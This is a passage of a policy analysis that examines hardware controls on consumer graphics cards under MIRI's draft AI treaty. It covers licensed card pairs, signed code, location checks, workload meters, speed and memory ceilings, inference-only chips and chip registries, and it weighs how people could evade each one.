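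Together the two cards amount to 0.85 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, they would take 138 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about 38 years to reach the ban at 10^24.

The fixed set is meant to stop people from shortening those times by adding cards. A small language model might have a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the cards split a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and share the results. By a common rule of thumb, the calculation takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A batch of 500,000 tokens therefore takes 3 × 10^15 operations.

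The pair finishes these calculations in 3.6 seconds. If each result takes up two bytes, the cards then share 2 GB in about 0.03 seconds. A cluster of 38 cards, just over the draft's limit, finishes calculating in 0.19 seconds but needs at least 16 seconds to share the results over the slow connection. The cluster would therefore train this model at less than a quarter of the pair's speed.

That is true only if the cards share results after every step. If they shared them once every hundred steps, sharing would add an average of 0.16 seconds to each step, and the 38 cards would be about ten times as fast as the pair. Whether the model would learn as well that way depends on the training method. A regulator could respond by slowing the connection further, but that would interfere with more legitimate uses of the cards.

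| Activity | What the controls do |
|---|---|
| Playing games online | Nothing, if the licence renews automatically |
| Playing games offline for six weeks | Slow the card once its licence runs out |
| Running a finished model that fits in 64 GB | Nothing, if both cards share the work |
| Training one small model on the pair | Nothing while the licence is valid |
| Training one model on four cards | Keep each pair fast but slow the traffic between pairs |
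| Training one model on 38 cards, sharing every step | Make the cluster slower than a single pair |
| Running 19 separate experiments on 38 cards | Nothing while the licences are valid |

The gap in the last row is serious. People looking for better training methods often run many small experiments, which don't need a fast link between pairs. A fixed set would do little to prevent that research, even though the results could make the permitted pair more dangerous.

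The monthly licence adds little protection by itself. A run that reached 10^22 FLOP in 138 days would need five licences, and a regulator that renewed them automatically would issue all five. Limiting the computation each licence allows would help more. A limit equivalent to six hours a day at full speed would never affect someone who plays games for three hours a day, but it would stretch the 138-day run to 18 months. An animator who leaves a card working overnight would need a higher limit, though, and other people could falsely claim to be animators to get one.

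### Running only signed code

Code signing controls which programs a device can run. An authority approves a program and issues a signature calculated from its exact contents. The device checks the signature before running the program. Even a small change to the program makes the signature invalid, so the owner cannot run an altered version without new approval.

For graphics cards, it is unclear what the authority should sign. A game contains many small programs called shaders, which tell the card how to draw light and surfaces. The driver usually translates them for the card in the owner's computer, and the authority could hardly sign every translated version in advance. It could instead sign the game and require the driver to translate only approved shaders, but the driver would have to enforce that rule on a machine its owner controls.

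General-purpose software is a bigger problem. Researchers train models with libraries that multiply whatever matrices a short script gives them. Once an authority approves such a library by signing it, anyone can use it for forbidden training by writing a new script. If the authority refuses to sign it, a chemist who uses the same library to simulate molecules may need approval for each new program. Even a web page can run code on the graphics card through the browser.

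In a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong, a participant, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, proposed a signed-code rule for expensive consumer hardware. He was responding to a claim that people will eventually be able to train superintelligence on a laptop unless governments adopt controls far more invasive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He thought that requiring high-performance chips to run only signed code would not be drastically more invasive than the IAEA's controls.

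Nick Tarleton replied that controlling widely used hardware was obviously more invasive. The proposer then specified that AI chips costing more than $1,000 would run only signed code. He didn't think this would meaningfully change anyone's life, since Android phones, iPhones, and the consoles on which most people play games already run only signed code.

Tarleton said he was comparing the number of people the rule would restrict with the number who handle uranium. He accepted that little might change in practice if people could still buy unrestricted general-purpose processors and only a few chipmakers had to comply. He could see why someone would call such a rule no more invasive than nuclear inspections. But he thought it mattered that the locks on phones and consoles "aren't legal mandates", and even more that people who want unrestricted machines can easily get them.

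The proposer's other comments suggest how he might answer. He told another participant that signed code on expensive clusters would be "reasonably annoying" but would make little economic difference outside AI. He also agreed that governments would need drastic measures once an ordinary laptop could train dangerous AI. He planned to avoid that point by stopping progress in training methods and chips, and to use the decades gained to build hardware that could block dangerous programs without exposing the owner's private data.

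Phones and consoles show that people will buy locked devices and that manufacturers can run a signing system for huge numbers of them. They are weaker evidence that the same system would prevent AI training. Apple and the console makers approve finished software, whereas people buy powerful computers partly to write their own programs. Android is even less comparable because it has long accepted apps that developers sign themselves, so a signature doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else approved the app.

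The $1,000 line also creates a problem for the compromise Tarleton described, because the unrestricted alternatives that make the rule easier to live with would also be available to a would-be trainer. The RTX 5070 launched well below $1,000, and someone who bought enough of them would still have a covered cluster. Faster cards would become exempt as they got cheaper. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. At that rate, the performance of a $1,999 RTX 5090 would cost about $980 after two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the price limit or base the limit on performance.

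### Location verification

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a message quickly. A server whose location the regulator knows sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the answer takes to return. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

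Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server, assuming the whole route was fibre. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says manufacturers could introduce this method with little delay because advanced chips already have some of the necessary functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that owners could use it to prove that their chips had not gone to someone under export restrictions.

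Export officials want to know which country a chip is in, but a regulator looking for secret clusters needs to know whether 38 gaming cards are in the same room. Timing over the internet can't show that, because an error of one millisecond in the round trip changes the estimated distance by 100 km, and delays on home connections often vary by more than a millisecond. Measuring distances directly between the cards would be more precise, but each card would have to detect and report others nearby.

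Most gamers would notice location checks only when offline or travelling. A researcher who took a laptop across a border might have to explain why. Location checks would not detect someone training a forbidden model in a permitted country.

### Metering workloads

A meter measures what a chip does rather than where it is. It could count arithmetic operations, record which number formats they used, and measure how much data passed between chips. The chip would sign the totals so that the owner could not edit them. The regulator could then compare the count with a training cap, or a licence could set a computing budget from which the count is deducted.

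CNAS describes how a data-centre operator could use such records to show a regulator how much computation or which dataset a training run used, without revealing the model or the data. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, would produce the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also covers verifiable reports of computation and of how an operator has connected its chips.

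On a gaming card, the count alone would do little to distinguish training from gaming, because a matrix multiplication that sharpens a game looks much like one that trains a model. The meter could also check for patterns typical of training, which tends to run for long periods and repeatedly changes the parameters stored in memory, while gaming usually stops overnight. But rendering a film and simulating a protein also run for days, and some simulations repeatedly update large arrays of numbers much as training does.

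A meter on each card also records only part of a large run. If 38 cards shared a run of 10^22 FLOP, each would be busy for 7.3 days and record about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, as many as an animator's card could record in an ordinary week. To measure the whole run, the regulator would have to know that the 38 cards were working together, which requires either reports about their connections or records of who owns them.

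*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* notes that Nvidia has already limited how well some of its consumer GPUs could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. Mining is easier to recognise than AI training because it repeats one publicly known calculation. Developers can train AI models in many ways, and one trying to avoid a meter could reorder the calculations or mix in other work.

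The most ambitious proposal would let regulators change the rules a chip enforces after it has been sold, without replacing the hardware. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which a separate processor on the device checks each job against the rules and can stop any job that breaks them. Trying to bypass the check would permanently disable the device.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggests rules that would cap the total FLOP in a training run or the size of its dataset. Several governments could approve each rule jointly, and the chip would accept only rules with all the required signatures. The design would be open source so people could check it for hidden functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out technical options designed for AI data centres, with the aim of deploying them by 2027. Supporters of the idea expected that consumer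 GPUs could probably be left out.

Updatable rules, if they could be made secure, would suit a regime whose limit falls as training methods improve. A fixed set of two cards might be safe when a customer buys it and too powerful three years later, but a regulator could tighten a software rule on cards it had already approved. Cards could therefore lose abilities after purchase. After an update, a gamer's games might run more slowly, and a researcher's program from the previous year might no longer run. Someone training a forbidden model would have a good reason to stay offline, so the card would need what amounts to an offline licence, which would make it stop working at full capacity if it went too long without new rules.

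### What exists and what is only a design

Many of the components needed for such controls are already in ordinary products. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, and many multiplayer games use a security device called a Trusted Platform Module to catch cheats. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and some commercial hardware requires an operating licence. However, CNAS warns that companies do not usually design these products to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

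No manufacturer sells a gaming card that uses these parts to enforce a limit on AI training. The fixed set for gaming cards described above is hypothetical, and the signed-code rule is a suggestion from a forum discussion. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a 2026 review of the field, describes chips with flexible guarantees as not ready for deployment and reports no active projects to build them. Current work is mostly at start-ups and mostly on verification software that uses chips' existing security features.

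*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses a draft US bill on chip security that excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, meaning products such as phones that do their computing outside data centres. The bill would also prohibit features that disable a chip without due process. A licence that expired automatically might break that rule even in a data centre, because the chip would stop before its owner had a chance to object.

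Some advocates of chip controls would postpone the decision about consumer hardware. The Astral Codex Ten essay defends Plan A, a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would regulate AI together and each could eventually halt the chips in the other's data centres. Plan A would leave laptops and phones alone unless production of consumer hardware was on course to roughly double from its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, according to the essay. Manufacturers might then have to redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI, but could sell unlimited numbers of the redesigned chips.

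The essay doesn't explain how a redesigned chip would allow games and finished AI models to run while preventing training. Plan A's trigger is based on how much hardware factories produce, not how much computation a dangerous model needs. If training methods improved threefold every year, the need for a new chip could arise well before production doubled, and manufacturers would still have to design it and wait for people to replace their old cards.

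## Limiting how fast consumer chips may be

A regulator could forbid the sale of fast chips to individuals instead of relying on licences, signatures and meters. A consumer card would run any program its owner chose, but the law would cap its speed.

A limit on chip speed is attractive because nobody has to monitor users. The manufacturer builds the limit into the card, and the owner never needs a licence, an internet connection or a visit from an inspector. Few companies have to comply, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all gaming cards, and Apple and a handful of others design the graphics processors in laptops and phones. An official can check a product by buying one in a shop and testing it.

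*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists limits on the sale of personal computers and gaming cards among the measures a halt might need. It rates this measure's readiness as low, the rating it gives to ideas that lack a working prototype. Slower gaming cards already exist, and Nvidia has made several for China to fit under US export limits. The low rating may instead reflect the compulsory monitoring of some devices, which the same entry covers.

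A ceiling on sales would not restrict cards that people already own, so it would take effect slowly, as those cards wore out. In the meantime, the fastest second-hand cards would become more valuable.

### Speed, memory and links

The simplest ceiling limits a chip's overall computing rate. The US export rules set theirs at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. According to PC Gamer, a chip's TPP is its highest result across number formats. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, had a TPP of 5,286. When the rules stopped its sale in China that November, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has 11% fewer processing cores. At the same clock speed as the 4090, the 4090D would have a TPP of about 4,708.

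*Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*, from Tom's Hardware, reports tests of the new card by the Chinese website Expreview. The card was 5.5% slower on average across 16 games and a little over 10% slower in 3D rendering. It generated small AI images nearly 10% more slowly but was about as fast with larger ones. So this ceiling did little to restrict AI, though it also had little effect on gamers. Expreview also raised the clock speed by 200 MHz, which would lift the rating to about 5,080, above the limit. A regulator would therefore have to rate each card at the highest speed its owner can set.

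A ceiling on low-precision arithmetic is more selective. The RTX 5090D, launched in January 2025, has the same cores and graphics speed as the RTX 5090. Nvidia cut only its advertised AI rate, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. That rate gives a TPP of 4,750 in 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

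Games draw most of the picture in 32-bit arithmetic, and many scientific simulations use 32 or 64 bits, so this cut hardly affects them. It slows image generators and the AI features that sharpen a game's picture or remove noise from video. A person chatting with a language model on their own card would notice less, because reply speed depends mainly on how fast the card reads the model from memory.

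Regulators cannot lower this ceiling very far without also slowing games. The RTX 5090's ordinary graphics circuits perform 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the card would have a TPP of about 3,350 even if Nvidia removed all the circuits for AI.

In 2025 new US restrictions stopped sales of the RTX 5090D too. TechNode's *Nvidia's special edition RTX 5090 DD for China to launch in August* (2025) relayed a rumour that its replacement would lose up to 35% of its cores and 20 to 30% of its gaming performance. Nvidia instead kept every core in the replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, and cut the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, fell from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes a second, which TweakTown says satisfies a US limit of 1.4 terabytes a second. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China* summarises Expreview's tests, in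 which games ran within 1 to 2% of the earlier version's speed, while AI and professional programs ran up to 25% slower. These are second-hand figures from one tester, but they suggest that a limit on memory separates gaming from AI better than a general speed limit does.

A limit on memory capacity restricts training AI models far more than using them. A finished model stored in 4-bit numbers takes up half a byte per parameter, so a card with 24 GB can hold at most 48 billion parameters. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, because the card must also store corrections and running averages, so the same card can train only 1.5 billion. A developer who accepts slower training can move some of these numbers into the computer's main memory.

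Limiting bandwidth has the opposite effect. A card normally has to read the whole model to generate each token, so with a 20 GB model it could generate at most 90 tokens a second at the original bandwidth and 67 at the reduced one. Training would slow down less because the card processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters. A bandwidth ceiling would therefore mostly slow down home use of AI, which a tool-only regime is supposed to allow.

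Both limits would hurt video editors and scientists, because high-resolution footage and large simulations need a lot of fast memory. Some laptops share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip, so a limit on graphics memory would limit the whole computer's memory. A 24 GB limit would rule out many ordinary laptops of this kind.

Manufacturers have already removed fast links between consumer cards. Nvidia's RTX 3090, from 2020, had a connector for a high-speed link to a second card, but the RTX 4090 did not. Few games used two cards by then, so gamers lost little. Video studios can do without the links because they can give each card its own frames to render, but scientists who split one simulation across several cards need them. Scher and colleagues say that chips connected by slow cables can run models but effectively can't train them with 2025 methods. This is true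 of large models, but a model small enough to train on one card needs no link.

A regulator could combine these ceilings. The SAFE Chips Act, a proposed US export law, would control any chip that exceeded any one of its limits on computing rate, density, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or the two bandwidths combined, according to 3DTested's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. The bill leaves out consumer and gaming hardware.

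### Redesigns and limits on use

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, objected to manufacturers redesigning chips to fit under a limit. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* reports her saying that if a redesigned chip could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The RTX 4090D still went on sale, and the RTX 5090D was available for months before new rules stopped it.

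Her objection makes sense for an export control. Under a ceiling on consumer sales, however, a manufacturer that designs a card with a TPP of 4,799 has complied with the law. If that card is still dangerous, the regulator has set the ceiling too high. Lowering it at short notice would be hard on manufacturers, because a new chip takes years to design.

Nvidia's driver licence also bans buyers from using its fast cards in data centres, but that would not stop someone from training a forbidden model at home.

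In 2021 Nvidia went further and made some cards slower at one task. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then a leading cryptocurrency, and cut its speed by about half. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another, so an owner could not remove the limit just by replacing the driver. Games ran at full speed, and Nvidia sold separate cards for mining.

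Miners eventually got around the limiter, but Nvidia only needed it to make gaming cards less profitable for them than other hardware. A miner who still wanted gaming cards could make up for the limit by buying two instead of one. Someone determined to train a forbidden model might do the same, and lower profit would not deter them.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Barnett and colleagues also propose hardware that can only do inference (running a finished model). They rate its readiness as medium, meaning it still needs significant work. If it succeeded, people could keep powerful AI tools at home without being able to make new ones.

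Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training performs the same calculation, then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations. It then changes the parameters. A designer could interfere with these later steps by storing the model's parameters in memory that only the manufacturer can write to, but then the owner could not install a different model. The designer could also limit the chip to coarse number formats, which are good enough for running a model but may not record the small corrections made in training. That barrier would weaken, however, because developers keep finding ways to train in coarser formats.

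The backward calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, like the forward one. Any chip that multiplies matrices and lets a program store the results can therefore train a model, even if inefficiently. A gaming card has to allow both, because games use their own programs to draw each scene.

Inference-only circuits would fit more easily into phones and laptops, many of which have a separate neural processor designed mainly for running models. A regulator could let this processor be fast but cap the speed of the graphics processor. Owners could then run AI locally at full speed. But the graphics circuits in a powerful gaming computer could still do a lot of training on their own.

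*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and running a model may also become less reliable as models gain more from extra computation while answering and as methods for adapting finished models improve. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, because the model trains by writing many attempts at a task and learning from the ones that score well. Writing the attempts can take most of the computation, and inference-only chips could do that part while a single unrestricted card updated the parameters.

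Such chips also wouldn't help if a dangerous model were already public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it "likely infeasible" for an authority to control all consumer hardware if that hardware can run the model. It adds that controls on data-centre chips could still be effective if home computers run the model much more slowly. This is an argument for an ordinary speed limit, which slows both training and use.

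### Fifty-three legal cards

A ceiling on each card does not limit how many cards one person can buy. A card with a TPP of exactly 4,800 is legal by itself, but 53 of them have a combined TPP of 254,400, just over MIRI's limit of 253,184 for an unmonitored cluster. Without the ceiling, 38 RTX 5090s would be enough to exceed that limit.

The draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 GB makes the difference even smaller. The RTX 5090D kept its 32 GB of memory, so 41 of them exceed that limit. By slowing the card, Nvidia raised the largest collection that someone could keep unmonitored from 37 cards to 40.

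The next table gives the number of cards needed to exceed the speed limit, with their cost at launch prices and the power they would draw at full load.

| Card | TPP | Cards needed | Cost of the cards | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 38 | $76,000 | 22 kW |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 54 | $124,000 | 31 kW |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 71 | $71,000 | 26 kW |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 91 | $68,000 | 27 kW |
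| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 129 | $71,000 | 32 kW |

Slower cards are cheaper, so a speed limit that took the RTX 5090 off the market would not make an equally powerful cluster cost more. The RTX 5090D V2 is an exception, since Nvidia charges $2,299 for it, more than for the faster original. A cluster with more cards needs more computers, uses more electricity and exchanges more data between cards. The limit would therefore make a secret cluster somewhat less efficient and easier to notice, which helps only if someone is looking for it.

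Chinese AI companies have shown that buyers will accept reduced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, AI developers were using the 5090D V2 even after its two rounds of cuts. China reportedly barred the card in May 2026 to steer its companies toward domestic chips. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reports that China has two routes to Nvidia computing power, cards that comply with the US limits and rentals abroad, and that both are running short.

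US officials have considered limiting total purchases instead. Fudan University describes a draft rule, withdrawn before publication, that would have based export licences on how much computing power a company wanted to buy in total. The lowest tier reportedly covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A similar rule for consumers would solve the aggregation problem, but sellers would have to know what each customer already owned. The ceiling's main advantage is that it doesn't require such records.

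The ceiling would also have to fall as training methods improved. Suppose the coalition divided its cluster limit by three each year and still wanted an evader to need 53 cards. The ceiling on each card would fall from 4,800 to 1,600 after one year, below the rating of every card in the table. After three years it would be 178, lower than the rating of about 330 for the graphics circuits alone in the PlayStation 5, a games console from 2020.

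### Top gaming cards and laptops

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft treaty, someone who helped write it said that banning the best consumer graphics cards would be "not so bad", but that banning consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. The same person expected desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI to count as AI chips under the treaty, because many are within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures.

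There are good reasons to draw the line there. Few people own a top gaming card, and those who lose theirs can play the same games with less detail. But most people need a laptop or a similar device for work, school and dealing with the government.

It is less clear where the line falls in numbers. The author guessed that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, and knew of no good published comparison. If that range describes computing rates, those laptops have a TPP of about 50 to 5,300. A ceiling of 4,800 would already exclude the fastest of them. If the ceiling fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach the slowest in just over four years. A regulator that promised not to restrict laptops would have to stop lowering the ceiling within that period, or find another way to slow the improvement in training methods.

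### Stopping chip progress

A more drastic proposal is to stop making chips faster. The LessWrong participant who suggested signed code for expensive hardware also argued that people could do this if faster chips ever forced a choice between further progress and a surveillance state. He thought this would not be necessary for more than a hundred years. He pointed out that nuclear power has become more expensive per watt under strict controls, so regulation can reverse a trend toward cheaper technology.

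MIRI's draft already includes part of this idea, a ban on research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of manufacturing them. Scher and colleagues want the ban partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. They add that governments might have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if it threatened verification. The coalition could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

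Barnett and colleagues describe a stricter plan, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories can make them, and these are so large, expensive and fragile that rival governments could easily check whether production had stopped. They think a moratorium that began early enough might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any controls on existing chips or on research.

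Scher and colleagues decided against a production ban in their draft because new chips can run useful AI systems under monitoring. A ban would still require inspectors to check that the factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

Other participants in the LessWrong discussion doubted that chip progress would be easy to stop. One asked why this ban should be easier to win than a ban on AI data centres, which nobody has achieved. Another said that fast matrix multiplication has many uses besides AI, so demand for it would remain strong. This participant also thought a hundred years far too long, because algorithms and chips are both improving and manufacturers are adapting laptops to run AI. In 10 to 15 years, the participant argued, people might be able to train models better than today's best on hardware that barely counts as a data centre.

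Under MIRI's limits, freezing chip speeds would gain little time by itself. If the fastest gaming card doubles in speed every two years, and the cluster limit falls to a third of its level each year as training methods improve, a single card would exceed the limit after 2.5 years. If chips stopped improving today, a card would exceed it after 3.3 years, about ten months later. If training methods stopped improving but chips did not, it would take 10.5 years.

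## Registering personal hardware

A limit on the speed of each gaming card does not stop someone from buying fifty of them. A chip registry, which records who holds which chips, could show the government who is gathering a large number. People could own fast cards and run any program on them, but they would have to report each sale or disposal.

### What a registry would record

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that records each high-performance chip's serial number, past owners, declared use and transfers. MIRI's draft treaty requires governments to keep registers of covered clusters, including the chips' location and connections, and to update them at least every 90 days. A registry of gaming cards could leave out the declared use, since nearly all owners would give the same answer, gaming. It would still need the holder's address, because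 the draft treaty counts chips in the same building together, whoever owns them.

A serial number on the box would not be enough to identify a card. Some workshops already rebuild gaming cards to fit servers, and a rebuilt card could have a new circuit board with a new number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving each state-of-the-art chip its own digital identity or marking the chip during production, either of which would survive a rebuild.

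The manufacturer would make the first entry, and governments could easily supervise this step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, estimates that the US government could register high-end AI chips by working with two or three companies. Shops would then add the buyer's name and address, and owners would report when they sold, gave away or scrapped a card.

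The last step, resale by private owners, is the weakest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry that owners update at every sale as highly feasible within a year, but the owners it considers include data-centre operators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on producers, sellers and resellers to track chips, and describes them as sophisticated companies fully capable of doing so. A student selling an old card for cash doesn't have those companies' resources for tracking it.

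The registry would find clusters by adding up the TPP of all the cards under one name or at one address. For example, if a buyer got 12 RTX 5090s from one shop in March, 14 from another in June and 12 from a third in September, no order would exceed 14 cards, but the registry would show 38, with a combined TPP of 254,752, just over the draft's limit. The registry would miss a cluster if ten friends bought four cards each, gave their own addresses, and then put all 40 in one garage.

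Barnett and colleagues suggest, but do not recommend, that besides limiting sales of consumer hardware, governments might "potentially mandate monitoring for certain hardware". They hope consumer computers will stay exempt unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little computing power. However, they want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder.

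### MIRI's rule for loose chips

The draft treaty asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is far less than requiring everyone to register their hardware. Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, authorities register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by day 100 and clusters of 16 during the second year, but never a single H100-equivalent.

They stop there partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters, and partly because they think other measures, such as whistleblower protection, will help expose new clusters.

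Neither reason applies well to gaming cards. The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024. If one in a hundred were as fast as an RTX 5090, that would be 350,000 cards a year, enough for about 9,200 clusters just over the limit. Whistleblowers are also less likely to help, because one person can run 38 cards alone, while a data centre has staff who might report it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful for finding clusters within a country. For clusters near the limit, they have more confidence in compulsory reporting, sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners who hand over their chips.

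"Reasonable efforts" could still include gathering useful records. The draft would have authorities collect manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. Shops could also report large orders as they came in, which would amount to a small registry of bulk buyers.

### Random checks by post

A government would also have to check whether the entries were true. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a way to do this for exported AI chips in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They suggested a registry because US export officials could not reliably tell where exported chips were supposed to be. Owners would report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks, officials would pick chips at random, and the owners would have to post them to a regional US trade office at short notice. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for signs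 of tampering and return it within a day or two.

The number of checks comes from a short formula:

checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of chips in the registry, N is the number of missing chips that officials want to be able to detect, and p is the chance of picking at least one of them. With a million chips, 10,000 of them missing and a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives a sample of 229 chips. Fist and Grunewald wanted a 90% chance of detection in every six-month period, so they doubled the sample to about 460 chips a year. They estimated that the full programme would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff.

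Random inspections work well against large-scale smuggling, when one chip in a hundred is missing. Finding one hidden cluster of gaming cards is much harder. If a registry held ten million cards and 38 had secretly gone to someone else, officials would need about 606,000 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At the $200 per inspection that CNAS assumes, that would cost $121 million every six months, not counting extra offices and staff.

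Short notice would also be less effective domestically. The scheme assumes that a smuggler could not get a chip back from China in time, but a card in a garage across town could be back with its registered owner by the evening. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes a similar objection to a US bill that would let officials choose "periodic" audits to check on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

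### Phones, drones and guns

Governments already keep registers of several things that people own, and the system for mobile phones is one of the most effective. Every phone has a 15-digit identity number, which it transmits when it connects to a network. Some countries keep a national list and require networks to block phones that are not on it. In Turkey, a phone from abroad stops working with a local SIM card after 120 days unless its owner pays to register it. Networks do most of the checking automatically, so each check costs little, and people have a strong reason to comply because they want their phones to work.

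Copied identity numbers are the main source of error in phone registries. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones sharing one number. Copying also makes the true compliance rate hard to measure, since a phone with a copied number looks properly registered. The larger difference between phones and graphics cards is that a graphics card works without a network. The card's driver could report the card's identity or location whenever the computer went online, but someone training a forbidden model could stay offline.

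Drone registration shows that a government can sign people up cheaply. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew drones weighing more than 250 grams. They filled in an online form and paid $5 for a three-year registration, and almost 300,000 owners registered in the first month. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it later that year. The compliance rate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many drones people own.

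The 2015 form would not have been enough for graphics cards. A hobbyist registered once and put the same number on every drone, so the FAA could not tell from its records whether an owner had one drone or forty. US rules now require most registered drones to broadcast their identity in flight, and hobbyists must list the serial number of each drone, or of its add-on transmitter, with the FAA. A registry of cards would need a similar list. But unlike a drone, which flies where people can see it, a card used for AI training can stay indoors permanently.

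Guns are a closer comparison, because owners can keep them at home for years without anyone noticing. Canada began registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1998. Owners had to hold a licence, register each gun and report transfers. The government had told Parliament that the firearms programme, which covered licensing as well as registration, would cost C$2 million after fees. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the justice department expected to have spent more than C$1 billion on the programme by 2005 and collected about C$140 million in fees. Canada abolished the register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012.

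Quebec created its own gun registry, and by the deadline in January 2019, owners had registered about 284,000 of an estimated 1.6 million guns, or 18%, though more followed later. Records also go out of date. New Zealand stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983, partly because so many entries were wrong, and started again 40 years later.

A chip registry would avoid some of these problems. Manufacturers could supply accurate data from the start, which nobody could do for rifles that had been in families for generations. Gamers may also object less than gun owners, since a graphics card is easier to replace and few people expect to keep one for life. But Quebec's experience suggests that a government should not expect most owners to register hardware they already have just because the law requires it.

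### Cards already sold and cards from abroad

A registry that started with new sales would miss every card already in use. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can track new AI chips considerably more easily than those already sold and distributed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so it would remain even if new chips soon came to make up most of the world's computing power. Someone could avoid a registry of new cards by buying 48 used RTX 4090s from 48 private sellers, which would exceed the draft's limit.

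A government could require online marketplaces to check a card's registration before listing it for sale. Older cards would then enter the registry as they changed hands, and owners who planned to sell would have a reason to register early. The check would still miss private cash sales and cards that owners never sold, although unsold cards matter less while they stay in separate homes.

A falling limit tends to make old hardware more important with time, when it would normally become less important. If the coalition cut its limit to a third each year, the number of RTX 4090s needed to exceed it would fall from 48 to six after two years. A government might therefore want records of cards it had considered harmless when people bought them.

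Broken cards would also leave errors in the registry. CNAS cites a retailer's figures suggesting that 2.5% of consumer graphics cards fail each year. At that rate, 250,000 cards in a registry of ten million would fail each year. If half of their owners threw the cards away without reporting it, the registry would gain 125,000 false entries a year, and someone hiding a working card could plausibly claim that it had broken and they had thrown it away.

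MIRI's draft treats a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and bans the unauthorised salvage or resale of the chip's parts. Applied to gaming cards, this ban would make it an offence to sell a broken card's cooling fan without authorisation. Buying back broken cards would be more practical. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy back broken AI chips at a reduced price.

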